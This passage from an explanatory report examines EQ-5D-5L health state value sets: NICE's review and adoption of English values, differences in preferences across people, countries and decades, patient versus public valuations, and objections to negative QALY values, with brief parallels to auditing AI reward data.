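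Some of the low answers were surely mistakes, since at least one person valued slight anxiety at −0.65, far below dead. But the correction cannot distinguish a mistake from a considered answer of 0.8. Its size comes from the assumed bell curve, and nobody measured how often people made mistakes. The team could have defended the median as a better summary than the mean, but they presented the value set as the public's average preferences.

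### What the outside experts concluded

A new study would be slow and expensive, so NICE and the Department of Health and Social Care first asked four academics for non-binding advice. NICE's *Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England* describes the procedure. None of the four had worked on the value set or the review. EuroQol paid for the work through an unconditional grant. NICE asked the experts not to discuss their findings with one another, passed their written questions to the value set and review teams, and shared the replies with all four.

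The criticism of the data was the best supported. Brouwer, in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, cites EuroQol's unpublished re-examination of the interviews. Under EuroQol's later rules, the team would have kept only 138 of the 998 interviews, because the checks would have caught interviewers who were not following the protocol and led to early action. Brouwer also fitted a simple model to the TTO answers alone and got values from about 1 to about 0, whereas the published value for the worst state was −0.285. The negative values therefore depended heavily on the discrete choice answers and on modelling assumptions.

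Manski (2019), in *NICE Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, thought the whole data collection should count as a pilot. He also objected to the hybrid model because the discrete choice questions did not specify how long the states would last. A respondent who imagines a day of severe pain is answering a different question from one who imagines ten years of it. Manski found the English team's defence unconvincing and thought it sometimes shifted the burden of proof to critics.

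Fiebig (2019), in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L*, was more sympathetic to the team. He considered the rounding a minor issue and saw no evidence that the flaws the reviewers had found biased the values much. He also compared the disputed model with a simpler one that did not divide people into groups. The two models gave values of 0.703 and 0.706 for state 22222, and 0.595 and 0.597 for 33333. Of the five states he compared, only 55555 differed much, at −0.284 and −0.235. This supports the team's claim that the convergence problem had little effect on most values, although both models used the same flawed data.

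The TTO interviews covered only 86 of 3,125 states, which Fiebig also said matters if the effects of health problems don't add up. For example, a questionnaire with two dimensions and two levels has four possible states. Values for three are enough to calculate the fourth if the effects of the two problems add up, but otherwise researchers have to ask about the fourth too. He cited Australian studies in which the first extreme problem lowered a state's value a lot and further ones lowered it less. The English team had tested for such effects, but Fiebig doubted that the states it chose could have revealed them.

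Fiebig and Manski agreed with the reviewers about the ceiling, and Brouwer thought the effect was too large to ignore. Abrams (2019) concentrated on the model in *Report on EQ5D-5L UK Valuation Study*. He traced its poor convergence partly to multiplying the amounts by a personal scale, where other researchers would have added a personal term. He said it would be "unwise" to use the results for health policy and warned that someone could challenge decisions based on them.

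Brouwer, Fiebig and Manski all wanted new interviews. Manski wanted to abandon the hybrid model, while Fiebig wanted to improve it by adding durations to the discrete choices. NICE declined to use the value set, citing concerns about its data and methods. Even OHE accepted that the doubts had made NICE's use of it "untenable".

None of this showed that the values were wrong. Brouwer stressed that no independent measure of the public's true preferences exists, so nobody could confirm or refute the value set directly, and a new study might produce similar numbers. NICE also continued to use the 3L values, which, as van Hout and colleagues pointed out, had never had a formal quality review like the one the new value set went through.

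### Building the checks into the new study

The first English study also had a steering group, chaired by the head of research and development at the Department of Health and including senior NICE staff and academics. Brouwer quotes the English team as saying that it had wanted to publish several alternative models, but the group "very firmly rejected" this because it feared that the uncertainty would let users of the value set game the system. The reviewers later criticised the published work for not showing how far the results depended on its assumptions. The steering group, which included people who would rely on the values, had thus discouraged disclosure that might have made the values easier to defend.

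Brouwer advised NICE to settle in advance who would decide what, to guarantee the researchers' freedom to publish, and to begin modelling only after the data had passed a quality check. He also wanted the quality criteria to be realistic and set before the interviews started, because any dataset will fail if the criteria are strict enough.

In October 2019 NICE announced a new study that EuroQol would fund. NICE, the health department and NHS England would advise, but academics would make the main decisions about methods. NICE expected the data and analysis by mid-2021, but the results appeared only in 2026.

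According to NICE, the study had a steering group of academics and representatives from the three public bodies and EuroQol. A separate quality control team, which included experts from outside both the study team and the steering group, reviewed the protocol, checked the data at several points fixed in advance, and tested the modelling for errors and reproducibility. Patients and members of the public, nominated by NICE's public involvement team, discussed the study's design, conduct and interpretation with the researchers. Other researchers can request the data.

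Checking the data earlier was probably the most important improvement. The review of the first study began after the interviews were over, when it was too late to retrain an interviewer or go back to a confused respondent. The new quality team could raise a problem while the researchers still had time to fix it.

The bodies involved were still not fully independent of one another. EuroQol licenses the questionnaire, paid for the study and was represented on its steering group, while NICE helped oversee the study and would later decide whether to adopt the resulting value set. The field is also small. Fiebig declared that he sat on the boards of two research centres, one employing a member of the English team and the other linked to one of the team's reviewers. Two of the reviewers, Hernandez Alava and Wailoo, later helped estimate the effect of the new value set on NICE's decisions.

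### Consultation and adoption

NICE consulted on the change in April and May 2026. It asked whether it had considered all the relevant evidence and interpreted it properly, whether the new wording of its manuals was appropriate, and whether any of the changes might lead to unlawful discrimination. It did not directly ask whether it should adopt the value set, although respondents could address this under "further comments". The consultation was better suited to finding problems with implementation than to reopening the decision.

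NICE acknowledged that the change could make treatments for some chronic and disabling conditions look less cost-effective, but it argued that the new values measured health benefits more accurately for all conditions. Lamb reports that NICE confirmed the adoption on 27 August 2026 in an interim methods statement, *Implementing the EQ-5D-5L value set*, which covers medicine appraisals and guidelines. Under the plan NICE had consulted on, the new values apply only to evaluations that start after the change, and NICE does not reopen old recommendations just to recalculate them.

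### What made the value set authoritative

Experienced researchers ran both studies, using a EuroQol interview protocol with about 1,000 people in each, and both sets of results passed peer review. Expertise alone therefore does not explain why NICE rejected one and accepted the other. Hernandez Alava and colleagues point out that peer reviewers usually do not see the data or code and lack the time for a full check.

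Representativeness does not explain it either. The second study's volunteers matched the population better on measured characteristics, but statisticians would normally trust the first study's random sample of addresses more.

The clearest differences were the quality of the interviews and the independent checks. These made the new value set easier to defend, but it could be used in practice only once NICE decided to adopt it. The 3L values had been used for years without such checks.

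The cost-effectiveness threshold has a different basis from a value set. The UK government proposed to let ministers direct NICE on the threshold and to remove NICE's duty to consult on the resulting changes to its methods. An elected government can reasonably claim the right to decide how much public money a QALY is worth, but what the public prefers is a question of fact that the government's critics can investigate. A value set therefore needs evidence that it reflects public preferences, as well as a mandate for its use.

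In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for decisions about limits on health care, which they called accountability for reasonableness. They reasoned that people may never agree on the right principles for sharing out care, but may still accept a decision that comes from a fair process. The process has to meet four conditions:

- publicity, meaning that anyone can see the decision and the reasons for it;
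- relevance, meaning that the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet health needs with limited resources;
- revision and appeal, meaning that people can challenge the decision and the decision-makers can change it;
- enforcement, meaning that someone makes sure the other three conditions hold.

The later stages of the English case do well on publicity. NICE published all four expert reports, including their criticisms of a study that its own staff had helped to oversee. Revision was also possible, though slow. Both van Hout and colleagues and Fiebig wanted regular updates, so that no value set would again stay in use for decades. Relevance is harder to judge. The first steering group's fear of gaming was a real reason for publishing only one model, but fair-minded people could disagree about whether it outweighed the case for openness.

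Critics have objected more broadly that the relevance condition gives little help when reasonable people accept the same reasons but weigh them differently. Annette Rid (2009) questioned how following the procedure would make a decision fair as well as legitimate. Gibson, Martin and Singer (2005), who studied priority-setting in hospitals, proposed a fifth condition, that decision-makers should reduce differences in power between participants. The dispute over the English model illustrates why these differences matter. Manski, an econometrician with long experience of measuring preferences, wrote that he found the English team's discussion of convergence impossible to understand, and a patient group with the same right to read it would have been even less able to use it.

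### Outside checks on what AI models are trained to maximise

An AI developer can train a model on a reward that no one outside the company has approved. A review like the English one would need each annotator's individual choices, the instructions they worked from, a record of whose answers the developer removed, and the code that turned the remaining answers into a reward. The published HH data would not be enough because they do not link choices to annotators. PRISM and Community Alignment were designed for research and allow much more checking. OpenAI and Anthropic also published data from their public consultations, but they chose what to release and when.

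The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes an Illinois law as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Similar laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If the Illinois auditors check compliance with similar duties, they will examine reward data only where a developer's framework makes commitments about collecting or using it. A developer could then pass every audit without anyone outside the company checking whether its annotators understood the task.

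## Differences between individuals, countries and decades

Even a value set that passes every quality check is an average over people who disagree, taken in one country at one time. The standard interview reveals little about how much individuals differ, because each person gives only ten time trade-off answers, too few to estimate the twenty amounts for that person.

### A value set for each person

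Schneider, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, got round this by asking people for the components of a value set directly. In August 2021 they recruited 1,000 people in the UK through Prolific, and they built a separate value set for each of the 874 who completed all the necessary steps. Half of the respondents finished within about eight minutes. The survey had three main parts:

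- Respondents rated slight, moderate and severe problems on a scale from 100 (no health problems) to 0 (extreme problems).
- They ranked the worst level of each dimension. Curing the worst of the five counted as 100 points, and they gave points to curing each of the others in comparison.
- They chose between state 55555 and being dead. If they preferred being dead, the software offered other states until it found one they considered about as bad as being dead. If they preferred 55555, they marked its place on a line from being dead to having no health problems.

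The paper illustrates the calculation with an invented respondent, who rates the five levels at 100, 90, 50, 30 and 0. For this person, a slight problem is 10% as bad as an extreme one, a moderate problem 50% and a severe problem 70%. The respondent gives the five dimensions 100, 60, 40, 80 and 70 points. (The paper prints 45 for the third, but its later figures fit 40.) Multiplying the percentages by the points gives the loss for each problem:

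| | Mobility | Self-care | Usual activities | Pain | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Moderate | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Severe | 70 | 42 | 28 | 56 | 49 |
| Extreme | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 70 |

The respondent considers state 51255 about as bad as being dead. That state loses 100 + 0 + 4 + 80 + 70 = 254 points. Full health has to be 1 and dead 0, so 254 points must equal a loss of 1:

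value of a state = 1 − (points lost / 254)

State 21211 loses 14 points and has a value of 0.945. The worst state loses all 350 points and has a value of about −0.38. (The paper rounds at each step and gets −0.35.)

The answer about being dead strongly affects the result. If the same person had equated being dead with 22222, slight problems on every dimension, then 35 points would equal a loss of 1 and the worst state, 55555, would have a value of −9. One real respondent's value for 55555 was −9.42, which alone lowers the average by about 0.01. The composite time trade-off would not have recorded a value below −1.

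Respondents differed most about severe states. The average value of state 22222 was 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.22, while the average for state 55555 was −0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.83. Most respondents (61%) would rather be dead than live in state 55555, but 39% would not.

Part of this spread is surely noise, so Schneider and colleagues checked the personal value sets against three further choices that each respondent made between health states. The value sets predicted 78.5% of these choices correctly, with 82% accuracy when the person's own values for the two states were far apart and 68% when they were close. People also answer inconsistently. In an analysis of 16 choice experiments, which Schneider and colleagues cite, only about 70% of respondents made the same choice when a question was repeated. A stronger test would compare the 78.5% with how often the average value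 set predicts the same choices, since people's values partly overlap.

### How little demographics explain

Schneider and colleagues measured how far apart two people were by taking the difference between their values for each of the 3,125 states, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. They then calculated how much of the total squared distance lay between demographic groups rather than within them. Age explained 2.6%, having children 1.7% and sex 0.1%. All the characteristics together, including education, income, religion and experience of illness, explained 7.8% in the paper's table and 8.5% in its text.

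Even 7.8% overstates how much the characteristics explain, because they divide 874 people into so many categories that randomly assigned labels would explain about 4.7% on average. But squaring the differences gives a lot of weight to the few people with extremely negative values. Demographics might explain more of how people rank the states, which this measure barely captures.

The direction of the age effect is also uncertain. The oldest group had the highest values, but it contained only 23 people aged 70 or over. *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, a systematic review, lists several analyses of British and American data in which values fell with age.

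Two people of the same age, sex and education can therefore differ much more than the averages of two age groups do. Ali and colleagues found similarly low agreement within each demographic group when people rated AI answers. Matching a sample to the census barely changes the overall average if the groups' averages are this close, and it gives almost no information about how much people disagree. According to the Irish study *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, quotas probably miss moral beliefs, the importance people attach to autonomy and their experience with death, as well as religion. The study offers only the hope that these correlate with traits recruiters can observe.

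### One group of patients, six value sets

Countries' averages differ enough to change how much good a treatment seems to do. *Comparing the EQ-5D-5L utility index based on value sets of different countries* (Gerlinger, Bamber and colleagues, 2019) scored the questionnaire answers of 313 patients in one clinical study with six national value sets. The last column gives what a complete cure would add per patient per year.

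| Value set | Average value | QALYs gained from a year of full health |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Canada | 0.698 | 0.302 |
| Japan | 0.699 | 0.301 |
| South Korea | 0.704 | 0.296 |
| England (the set NICE rejected) | 0.713 | 0.287 |
| Uruguay | 0.818 | 0.182 |

If the cure cost £9,000 a year, its ICER would be about £23,800 with the Dutch values and £49,500 with the Uruguayan ones, although both figures are based on the same patients' answers.

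Whether a patient has got better or worse can also depend on the value set. Suppose someone moves from 44444 (severe problems on every dimension) to 55511, where they can no longer walk, wash or carry out their usual activities but have no pain or anxiety. This change is an improvement of 0.679 with the Dutch values and a deterioration of 0.169 with the Uruguayan values. Rescaling one set could not remove this difference, because the two sets rank the states in opposite orders.

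### Patterns in Asia and Europe

*Do health preferences differ among Asian populations* (Yang, Purba and colleagues, 2022) compared discrete choices from valuation studies in eleven Asian countries and regions. All eleven studies used EuroQol's protocol and the same 196 pairs of health states. For each pair of studies, Yang and colleagues fitted a joint model and counted how many of its 20 amounts differed significantly between the two. The count averaged 9.3 and ranged from 2 (Malaysia and Taiwan) to 16 (Malaysia and Singapore).

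The count is hard to interpret because choice experiments have no natural unit. If two populations have the same priorities but one chooses less consistently, all of that population's amounts shrink together. This seems to explain much of the gap between Malaysia and Singapore. Each of Singapore's 20 amounts is smaller than Malaysia's, typically by more than a third. Singapore also had the most respondents, which makes small differences easier to detect.

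Yang and colleagues also compared each dimension's share of the total loss, which avoids the problem of units. No dimension's share differs by more than about 4 percentage points between Malaysia and Singapore, but larger differences remain between other pairs of countries. Mobility's share is 35% in South Korea and 25% in Malaysia, and pain's share is 29% in Vietnam and 15% in Indonesia.

Mobility was the most important dimension in all of the eleven places except Vietnam, where pain came first. In all eleven, the three dimensions about functioning (mobility, self-care and usual activities) together counted for more than pain and anxiety. Yang and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Canada, England, the Netherlands and Spain, where the two groups of dimensions had about equal weight. One proposed reason is that losing mobility is less of a burden in rich Western countries,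 which have better infrastructure and less manual work, but mobility also came first in Japan and Singapore, which are rich too.

European countries differ in other ways. Pinheiro, Feldens and colleagues (2024), in *In varietate concordia*, compared the 13 value sets then available in the European Union. Pain was the most important dimension in nine countries, anxiety/depression in three and mobility only in Hungary. The researchers then sorted the countries with a procedure that starts with each country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They settled on five clusters:

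- Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden
- Hungary, Italy and Portugal
- Poland and Romania
- France and Spain
- Denmark and Ireland, where anxiety/depression came first

Neither geography nor language predicts all of these groups. Some of the groups also changed when Pinheiro and colleagues allowed for the statistical uncertainty in each country's amounts. Romania joined Hungary, Italy and Portugal, leaving Poland in a group of its own.

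France and Spain may cluster together because of how researchers publish their tables. According to Pinheiro and colleagues, Spain's loss for extreme problems with usual activities is only 0.018, and all of Spain's losses lie within a range of 0.14. Five losses that small would give the worst state a value of at least 0.35, yet Gerlinger and colleagues had a patient with a value of −0.198 even using the older Spanish values. Most likely, the Spanish table lists the extra loss at each step from one level to the next, and the clustering treated these steps as total losses from full health. Pinheiro and colleagues note that the values in this cluster barely change between severe and extreme problems, and they accept that the methods behind the original sets could be the cause.

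### Culture or method?

Researchers often attribute differences between value sets to culture, and NICE says value sets are specific to a country because of cultural and demographic differences. There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared countries' values with nearly the same cultural scales that Zhang and colleagues used to vary AI answers. The scales did not explain why health values differed, but the study combined several survey methods, which could have hidden an effect of culture.

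Faults in particular studies are easier to identify. Sajjad, Versteegh and colleagues (2023), in *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’; application for EQ-5D-3L*, reviewed twelve European value sets for the older questionnaire and found several:

- Translation. The worst level of mobility in English was "confined to bed". The Polish wording implied being bedridden, which may have lowered Polish values for those states.
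- Interviewing. Portuguese interviewers could choose their own sequence of offers in the time trade-off, where most countries fixed it. The Portuguese set gives state 33331 a value of −0.536 and the clearly worse state 33333 a value of −0.496.
- Sampling or other methods. Germany's values were the highest of the twelve. When researchers valued the new questionnaire there about a decade later, the German values were close to those of other European countries.

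The German case is the most instructive, because for years anyone could have read the high values as a fact about Germans.

EuroQol's current protocol rules out some of these explanations. Respondents in the eleven Asian studies saw the same pairs of states in the same software, so the selection of questions can't explain the differences. Interviewers are also an unlikely cause, because they have little influence on discrete choices. The version of the protocol may matter for time trade-off values, since the early version didn't prevent the interviewer problems that EuroQol later fixed. Among the 13 European studies, only the Dutch and Spanish ones used that version. When Pinheiro and colleagues repeated their analysis without these two, the other countries stayed in much the same groups.

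The protocol does not control who takes part, how well a translation matches the English or which model the analysts choose. China's first study recruited only in cities, while Indonesia's had quotas for urban and rural residence, religion and ethnicity. A review of 55 studies, *How Far Have We Come With EQ-5D-5L Value Sets* (2025), found that 87.3% used the standard protocol, but only 51% combined time trade-off answers with discrete choices.

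Method and date can have a large effect even within almost the same population. When Gerlinger and colleagues scored the 313 patients, the average was 0.610 if they converted the answers to the older UK values and 0.713 if they used the newer English values. That gap of about 0.10 is far larger than the gaps between Canada, England, Japan and South Korea in the table above. Before attributing a difference between two countries to culture, researchers would need to know how much two studies of the same country typically differ.

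### Asking the same country again

A few countries have now repeated a valuation. Liao, Yang and Luo, in *Is There a Shelf Life for EQ-5D Value Sets*, compared time trade-off results about a decade apart in China and Singapore:

| | China, 2012 | China, 2023 | Singapore, 2014–15 | Singapore, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value below full health | 0.881 | 0.967 | 0.823 | 0.960 |
| Lowest value | −0.339 | −0.541 | −0.569 | −0.653 |
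| Dimension with the largest loss | Mobility | Pain | Anxiety/depression | Pain |

In China, the smallest possible loss from full health fell from 0.119 to 0.033, so curing the mildest problem would now gain less than a third as many QALYs as before.

Liao and colleagues conclude that public preferences evolve, but accept that better methods and a changed population may explain part of the difference. The methods probably explain much of it. Low values for mild states and few values below dead were typical faults of EuroQol's first national studies, and the two Chinese results differ in these respects. The sample also changed. Yang and Luo, in *Re-Estimating an EQ-5D-5L Value Set for China*, describe recruiting 1,206 people in 15 regions, using quotas for rural and urban residents that the first study did not have.

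Singapore's move to pain as the most important dimension, ten years after the 2014–15 study, is weak evidence that the public has changed its priorities, although it looks more like a change of mind. Two tasks in the earlier study had already given different results for which dimension mattered most. Anxiety/depression had the largest loss in the time trade-off, while mobility had the largest in the discrete choices that Yang and colleagues analysed.

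In Denmark, by contrast, the first study, in 2019, already used the improved protocol. Jensen, Sørensen and colleagues repeated part of it in 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine (*Stability of Danish Population Health Preferences Over Time*). They held 100 interviews about ten health states and gave 1,003 people discrete choice questions online. None of the ten average values had changed significantly, and the dimensions kept the same order of importance, although mobility and self-care had gained some weight.

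This supports the view that better interviewing produced much of the change in Asia. But the Danish test was small and covered only five years, half as long as the Asian comparison. With about 100 answers, EuroQol's pilot could estimate the average value of a severe state only to within roughly 0.12, so the Danish interviews could have missed a change large enough to affect funding decisions.

The longest gap is in the Netherlands, for a related measure called the disability weight. Public health agencies use it to measure the burden of disease. It runs from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for the greatest loss, the reverse of a health state value. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* reports a survey from June 2023, the first update since 1997. The 1997 weights came from medical experts who answered complex trade-off questions. For the new weights, 3,994 members of the public read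 descriptions of two people and chose the healthier one. Because both the judges and the question changed, comparing the two sets of weights could not show how Dutch opinion had changed.

The Dutch researchers compared their results with a European study. Across 140 conditions, the two sets of weights had a correlation of 0.942, yet 76 of the Dutch weights fell outside the European study's margins of error. Their paper also found correlations above 0.95 between Dutch people of different ages, sexes and levels of education, and concluded that these characteristics had no influence on the answers. The high correlations alone don't establish this, because the Dutch and European weights were almost as strongly correlated and more than half of them still differed.

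### When is a value set out of date?

*The impact of demographic change on value set validity and obsolescence* (Jonker, 2024) lists several ways a value set can become obsolete: methods improve, the agencies that use the values change their requirements, people's preferences shift, and the population itself changes. Jonker tested the effect of population change using the original interviews behind the older UK, Japanese and US value sets. For each dimension, his model gave every combination of age group and sex its own multiplier for how strongly that group minded problems of that kind. He then averaged the groups twice, weighting them first by their share of the population at the time of the survey and then by their share in 2022.

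The groups differed, and all three populations had aged, but no amount in any of the value sets changed by more than 0.01. In Japan, for example, the share of adults who are women aged 75 or over rose from 5.3% to 11.4%. Even if these women minded a problem 20% more than everyone else, the increase would raise the average loss for that problem by only about 1.2%, from 0.400 to 0.405.

This weakens one of NICE's arguments for replacing the 1990s value set, that the make-up of the population had changed. It doesn't affect NICE's other arguments, that people's priorities and the methods of measuring them have changed. Jonker assumed that each group's preferences had stayed the same, so his test can't detect whether 80-year-olds today have different preferences from 80-year-olds in 1998.

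According to Jonker, there are no generally accepted expiry dates for value sets and no agreed thresholds for declaring one obsolete. Reweighting old interviews, as he did, costs little but only detects changes in the makeup of the population. A small repeat survey like the Danish one can detect changes in opinion if they are large. A full new study is the most sensitive, but it usually introduces new methods too, so nobody can tell what caused the change. Ideally, researchers would ask a new sample some of the old questions in the old way before changing anything.

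They would also have to decide in advance how much change is too much. Yang and colleagues mention 0.05 as the smallest difference in value that matters, which could be a starting point. AI developers could run the same kind of check by giving a fixed set of comparisons to new annotators every year, and they would need a threshold too.

### Pooled value sets

Many countries have no value set, and some decisions, such as the joint purchase of a vaccine, affect several countries at once. For these cases, Sajjad and colleagues built a single European set for the older questionnaire. They used the twelve published national formulas to calculate values for each of the 243 states, then fitted one additive formula to all 2,916 values. They preferred published formulas to the original interviews because each national team had used local knowledge to decide which answers to exclude. Using the formulas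 also meant that they did not need permission to use anyone's data and could easily add new countries.

The average reflects the faults of the national sets as well as the public's preferences. Sajjad and colleagues considered adjusting for the quality of each study but decided against it because they thought unusual features might reflect a good understanding of the country. As a result, the Portuguese set, which contains illogical values, counts as much as any other. The method also treats the 2,916 calculated values as if they were observations, so it ignores the uncertainty in each national survey.

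The pooled formula's values differ from the countries' own values by about 0.15 (root mean square error). This gives a rough idea of how far off the pooled values might be for a country without a value set.

Whoever pools the sets must also decide how much weight to give each country. The main version weights countries equally, so Slovenia has as much influence as Germany. Sajjad and colleagues also weighted countries by population and reported that this made little difference. Most individual amounts did change little, but the small differences add up, and the worst state has a value of −0.58 with equal weights and −0.48 with population weights. Population weighting also gives the most influence to Germany, whose old values were probably wrong. Developers who train a reward model on comparisons from annotators in several countries face the same decision. If they don't choose the weights,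 the number of comparisons from each country determines them.

Regional sets are a compromise. PECUNIA's *Pan-European and Supra-National EQ-5D value sets* offers both the European set and "supra-national" sets for groups of countries, built from ten national value sets for the newer questionnaire. Grouping helps only if the countries in each group have similar values. These groups were chosen in advance, with Nordic countries in one and English-speaking countries in another. Pinheiro and colleagues, however, found that Denmark's values were closer to Ireland's than to Sweden's. For Asia, Yang and colleagues advise against a continental set.

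Averaging the Dutch and Uruguayan values would hide the disagreement between them. State 44444 has a value of −0.289 in the Dutch set and 0.353 in the Uruguayan set, so a pooled set would put it at 0.03, about as bad as being dead, which matches neither country's values. Moving from 44444 to 55511 would be an improvement of 0.255 in the pooled set, though it is a loss in the Uruguayan set. National value sets hide disagreement within a country in the same way. An average of −0.37 for the worst state does not show that 39% of Schneider and colleagues' respondents would rather live in it than be dead.

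## Patients, the public and citizens: whose judgement counts

Hardly any of the respondents who value state 55555 in a national survey have lived in it, so they have to imagine it, although people with severe health problems could describe it from experience. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation for a health state classification system* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) separates two choices that researchers often run together: whether to ask patients or the public, and whether people value their own current health or a state an interviewer describes. Most studies compare patients rating their own health with members of the public imagining a state, so both choices change at once.

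### Living in a health state and imagining it

The values people give seem to depend a great deal on whether they are valuing their own health or a described state. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia Health States* (Rowen, Mulhern and colleagues, 2015) cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to the same described states, although patients' values were lower when the task was a time trade-off (TTO). Patients gave higher values than the public when they valued their own health.

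Sweden has one EQ-5D-5L value set based on people's valuations of their own current health and another based on valuations of imagined states. The second comes from *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* (Sun, Chuang and colleagues, 2022), which used EuroQol's standard interview and analysed answers from 775 people.

| | People valuing their own health | People imagining the states |
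|---|---|---|
| No problems (11111) | 0.976 | 1 (by definition) |
| Worst state (55555) | 0.244 | −0.314 |
| Average of all states | 0.605 | 0.471 |
| States below 0 | None | 138 |
| Dimension with the most weight | Anxiety/depression | Pain/discomfort |

Mild states generally have lower values in the own-health set than in the imagined set, and severe states have higher ones. Ten extra years in the worst state amount to 2.44 QALYs with the own-health values and −3.14 with the imagined values. Curing someone in that state gains 0.73 QALYs a year with the own-health values and 1.31 with the imagined ones. Using own-health values therefore raises the estimated benefit of extending severely ill people's lives and lowers the estimated benefit of improving their health.

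The high values that people in severe states give their own health are uncertain, partly because so few people that ill answer surveys. Burström, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states*, built a similar set for the older questionnaire and gave the worst state a value of 0.34. Brazier and colleagues report that only 0.1% of the 46,169 people in the data, or about 46, were at the worst level of mobility. The people most affected by their illness may be the least able or willing to take part, which would push the values up. Respondents also did the trade-off without an interviewer or a practice question, an approach that had worked badly in EuroQol's pilots. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that measurement methods explain most of the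 gap between patients' and healthy people's judgments.

In the dementia study, Rowen and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. They asked 71 people with mild dementia and 78 members of the public to value eight health states using the TTO. The patients' average was lower for every state, by 0.13 to 0.27. The researchers also asked 71 carers and another 77 members of the public about eight states from a questionnaire designed for carers. The carers valued the worst of these at 0.05, compared with 0.37 for the public. Moving someone from the worst state to the best would gain 0.81 QALYs a year with the carers' values and 0.55 with the public's.

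Part of the gap between patients and the public may have little to do with dementia, since patients also gave a lower value to the state with no problems (0.82 against 0.96). The patients' average age was 78, compared with 50 for the public, and people may value ten more years of life differently at 78. Rowen and colleagues found that demographic differences did not explain the gap. But more than 90% of the patients were over 65, compared with about a fifth of the public sample, so it is hard to separate the effects of age and dementia in these data.

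### Adaptation and the narrow focus of imagined illness

Someone who is asked to imagine blindness tends to think about the shock and disruption of going blind, whereas a person who has been blind for ten years has had time to adjust. Brazier and colleagues say that people usually underestimate how well they would adapt to physical conditions. People also tend to concentrate on what they would lose to an illness and forget the parts of life it would not affect. The EQ-5D-5L may encourage this because it describes a state only as a list of five kinds of problem.

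*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed arguments from 82 papers and found several kinds of adaptation. People may get better at using the abilities they still have, find new goals, or take up new activities, as when a paralysed cyclist starts a wheelchair sport. They may also limit their hopes to what seems achievable. Learning a skill clearly makes life better, but if people value their health state highly because they have lowered their hopes, it is less clear that this should reduce their claim to treatment.

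People may adapt less well to mental illness. Rowen and colleagues cite a study in which patients with depression gave depression states lower values than the public did. The weight of anxiety/depression in the Swedish own-health values is also consistent with this. Healthy people may therefore overestimate how bad it is to use a wheelchair and underestimate how bad it is to live with depression.

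Patients also have trouble imagining other states of health. A person who has had arthritis for twenty years must imagine full health to answer a TTO question about their own health. Brazier and colleagues think this may be as hard as it is for a healthy person to imagine arthritis. Patients may also read the questionnaire differently. One person with a spinal cord injury took a question about walking to mean getting about in a wheelchair. A patient and a member of the public can therefore have different lives in mind when they value the same five-digit code.

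### The case for each group

NICE uses the public's values, while Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers values from people living with the condition. According to Sun and colleagues, the agency reasons that these people know the condition best and that values should reflect how people adapt to it.

A common argument for asking the public is that taxpayers fund the health service, which gives everyone a claim to a say in how it spends its money. But patients pay taxes too, and paying for the service doesn't mean that healthy people know what an illness is like.

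Another argument treats the health service as insurance. People choose insurance before they know which illnesses they will get, so the preferences that matter are the ones they hold at that point. This resembles John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose fair rules without knowing their own place in society. Healthy respondents don't know which illnesses they will get, so they have no vested interest in any one treatment. But the veil is supposed to hide only which position a person will occupy, and people need to know what each position is like to choose well. The insurance argument also fits poorly for people born with a disability, who never had a chance to choose beforehand.

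Patients' vested interests can push their values up or down. A patient who wants the health service to fund a cure has a reason to value their current health low, while one who wants a life-extending drug has a reason to value it high. Honest answers can also work against patients. PIPC, a US group that campaigns against QALYs, warns that disabled people with good support may rate their quality of life so highly that a treatment can show almost no gain.

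Brazier and colleagues suggest a compromise in which members of the public learn about patients' experience before they value a health state. This would address their lack of knowledge, although whoever chose the information could influence the answers. Sun and colleagues recommend that Swedish analysts calculate results with both value sets for now. That would at least show which funding decisions depend on the choice of value set.

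### When a longer life counts as a loss

Disability advocates have long objected that extending a disabled person's life gains fewer QALYs than extending a healthy person's. In *The QALY is ableist*, Schneider (2021) objects more narrowly to health state values below 0, with an argument meant to persuade even people who accept QALYs in general.

He imagines a patient, Alice, whose health state has a public value of −0.1. A new treatment would give her ten more years in that state at no extra cost. The calculation counts those years as −1 QALY, so the treatment appears harmful, even if Alice enjoys her life and wants to live longer.

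The same thing can happen unnoticed in a group. Bob and Claire have the same disease as Alice, but their states have values of 0.2 and 0.4. A treatment adds ten years to each life without improving anyone's health, and Schneider assumes a threshold of £20,000 per QALY. (The paper's text gives the extra cost as £19,000, but its calculations use £38,000 per person.)

| Patients | Average gain in QALYs | ICER |
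|---|---|---|
| Bob and Claire | 3.00 | £12,667 |
| Bob, Claire and Alice at −0.1 | 1.67 | £22,800 |
| Bob, Claire and Alice at 0 | 2.00 | £19,000 |

Because of Alice's negative value, nobody in the group gets the treatment. A committee that saw only the average of 0.167 would not know why.

Negative values are not rare. The older UK set gives them to 84 of its 243 states, and Schneider estimates that about 1.5% of English adults are in one of those 84 states. He also cites a study of 2,073 patients waiting for hip replacements, in which 18.9% were in such a state. In the English EQ-5D-5L set that NICE rejected, only 5.1% of states had negative values.

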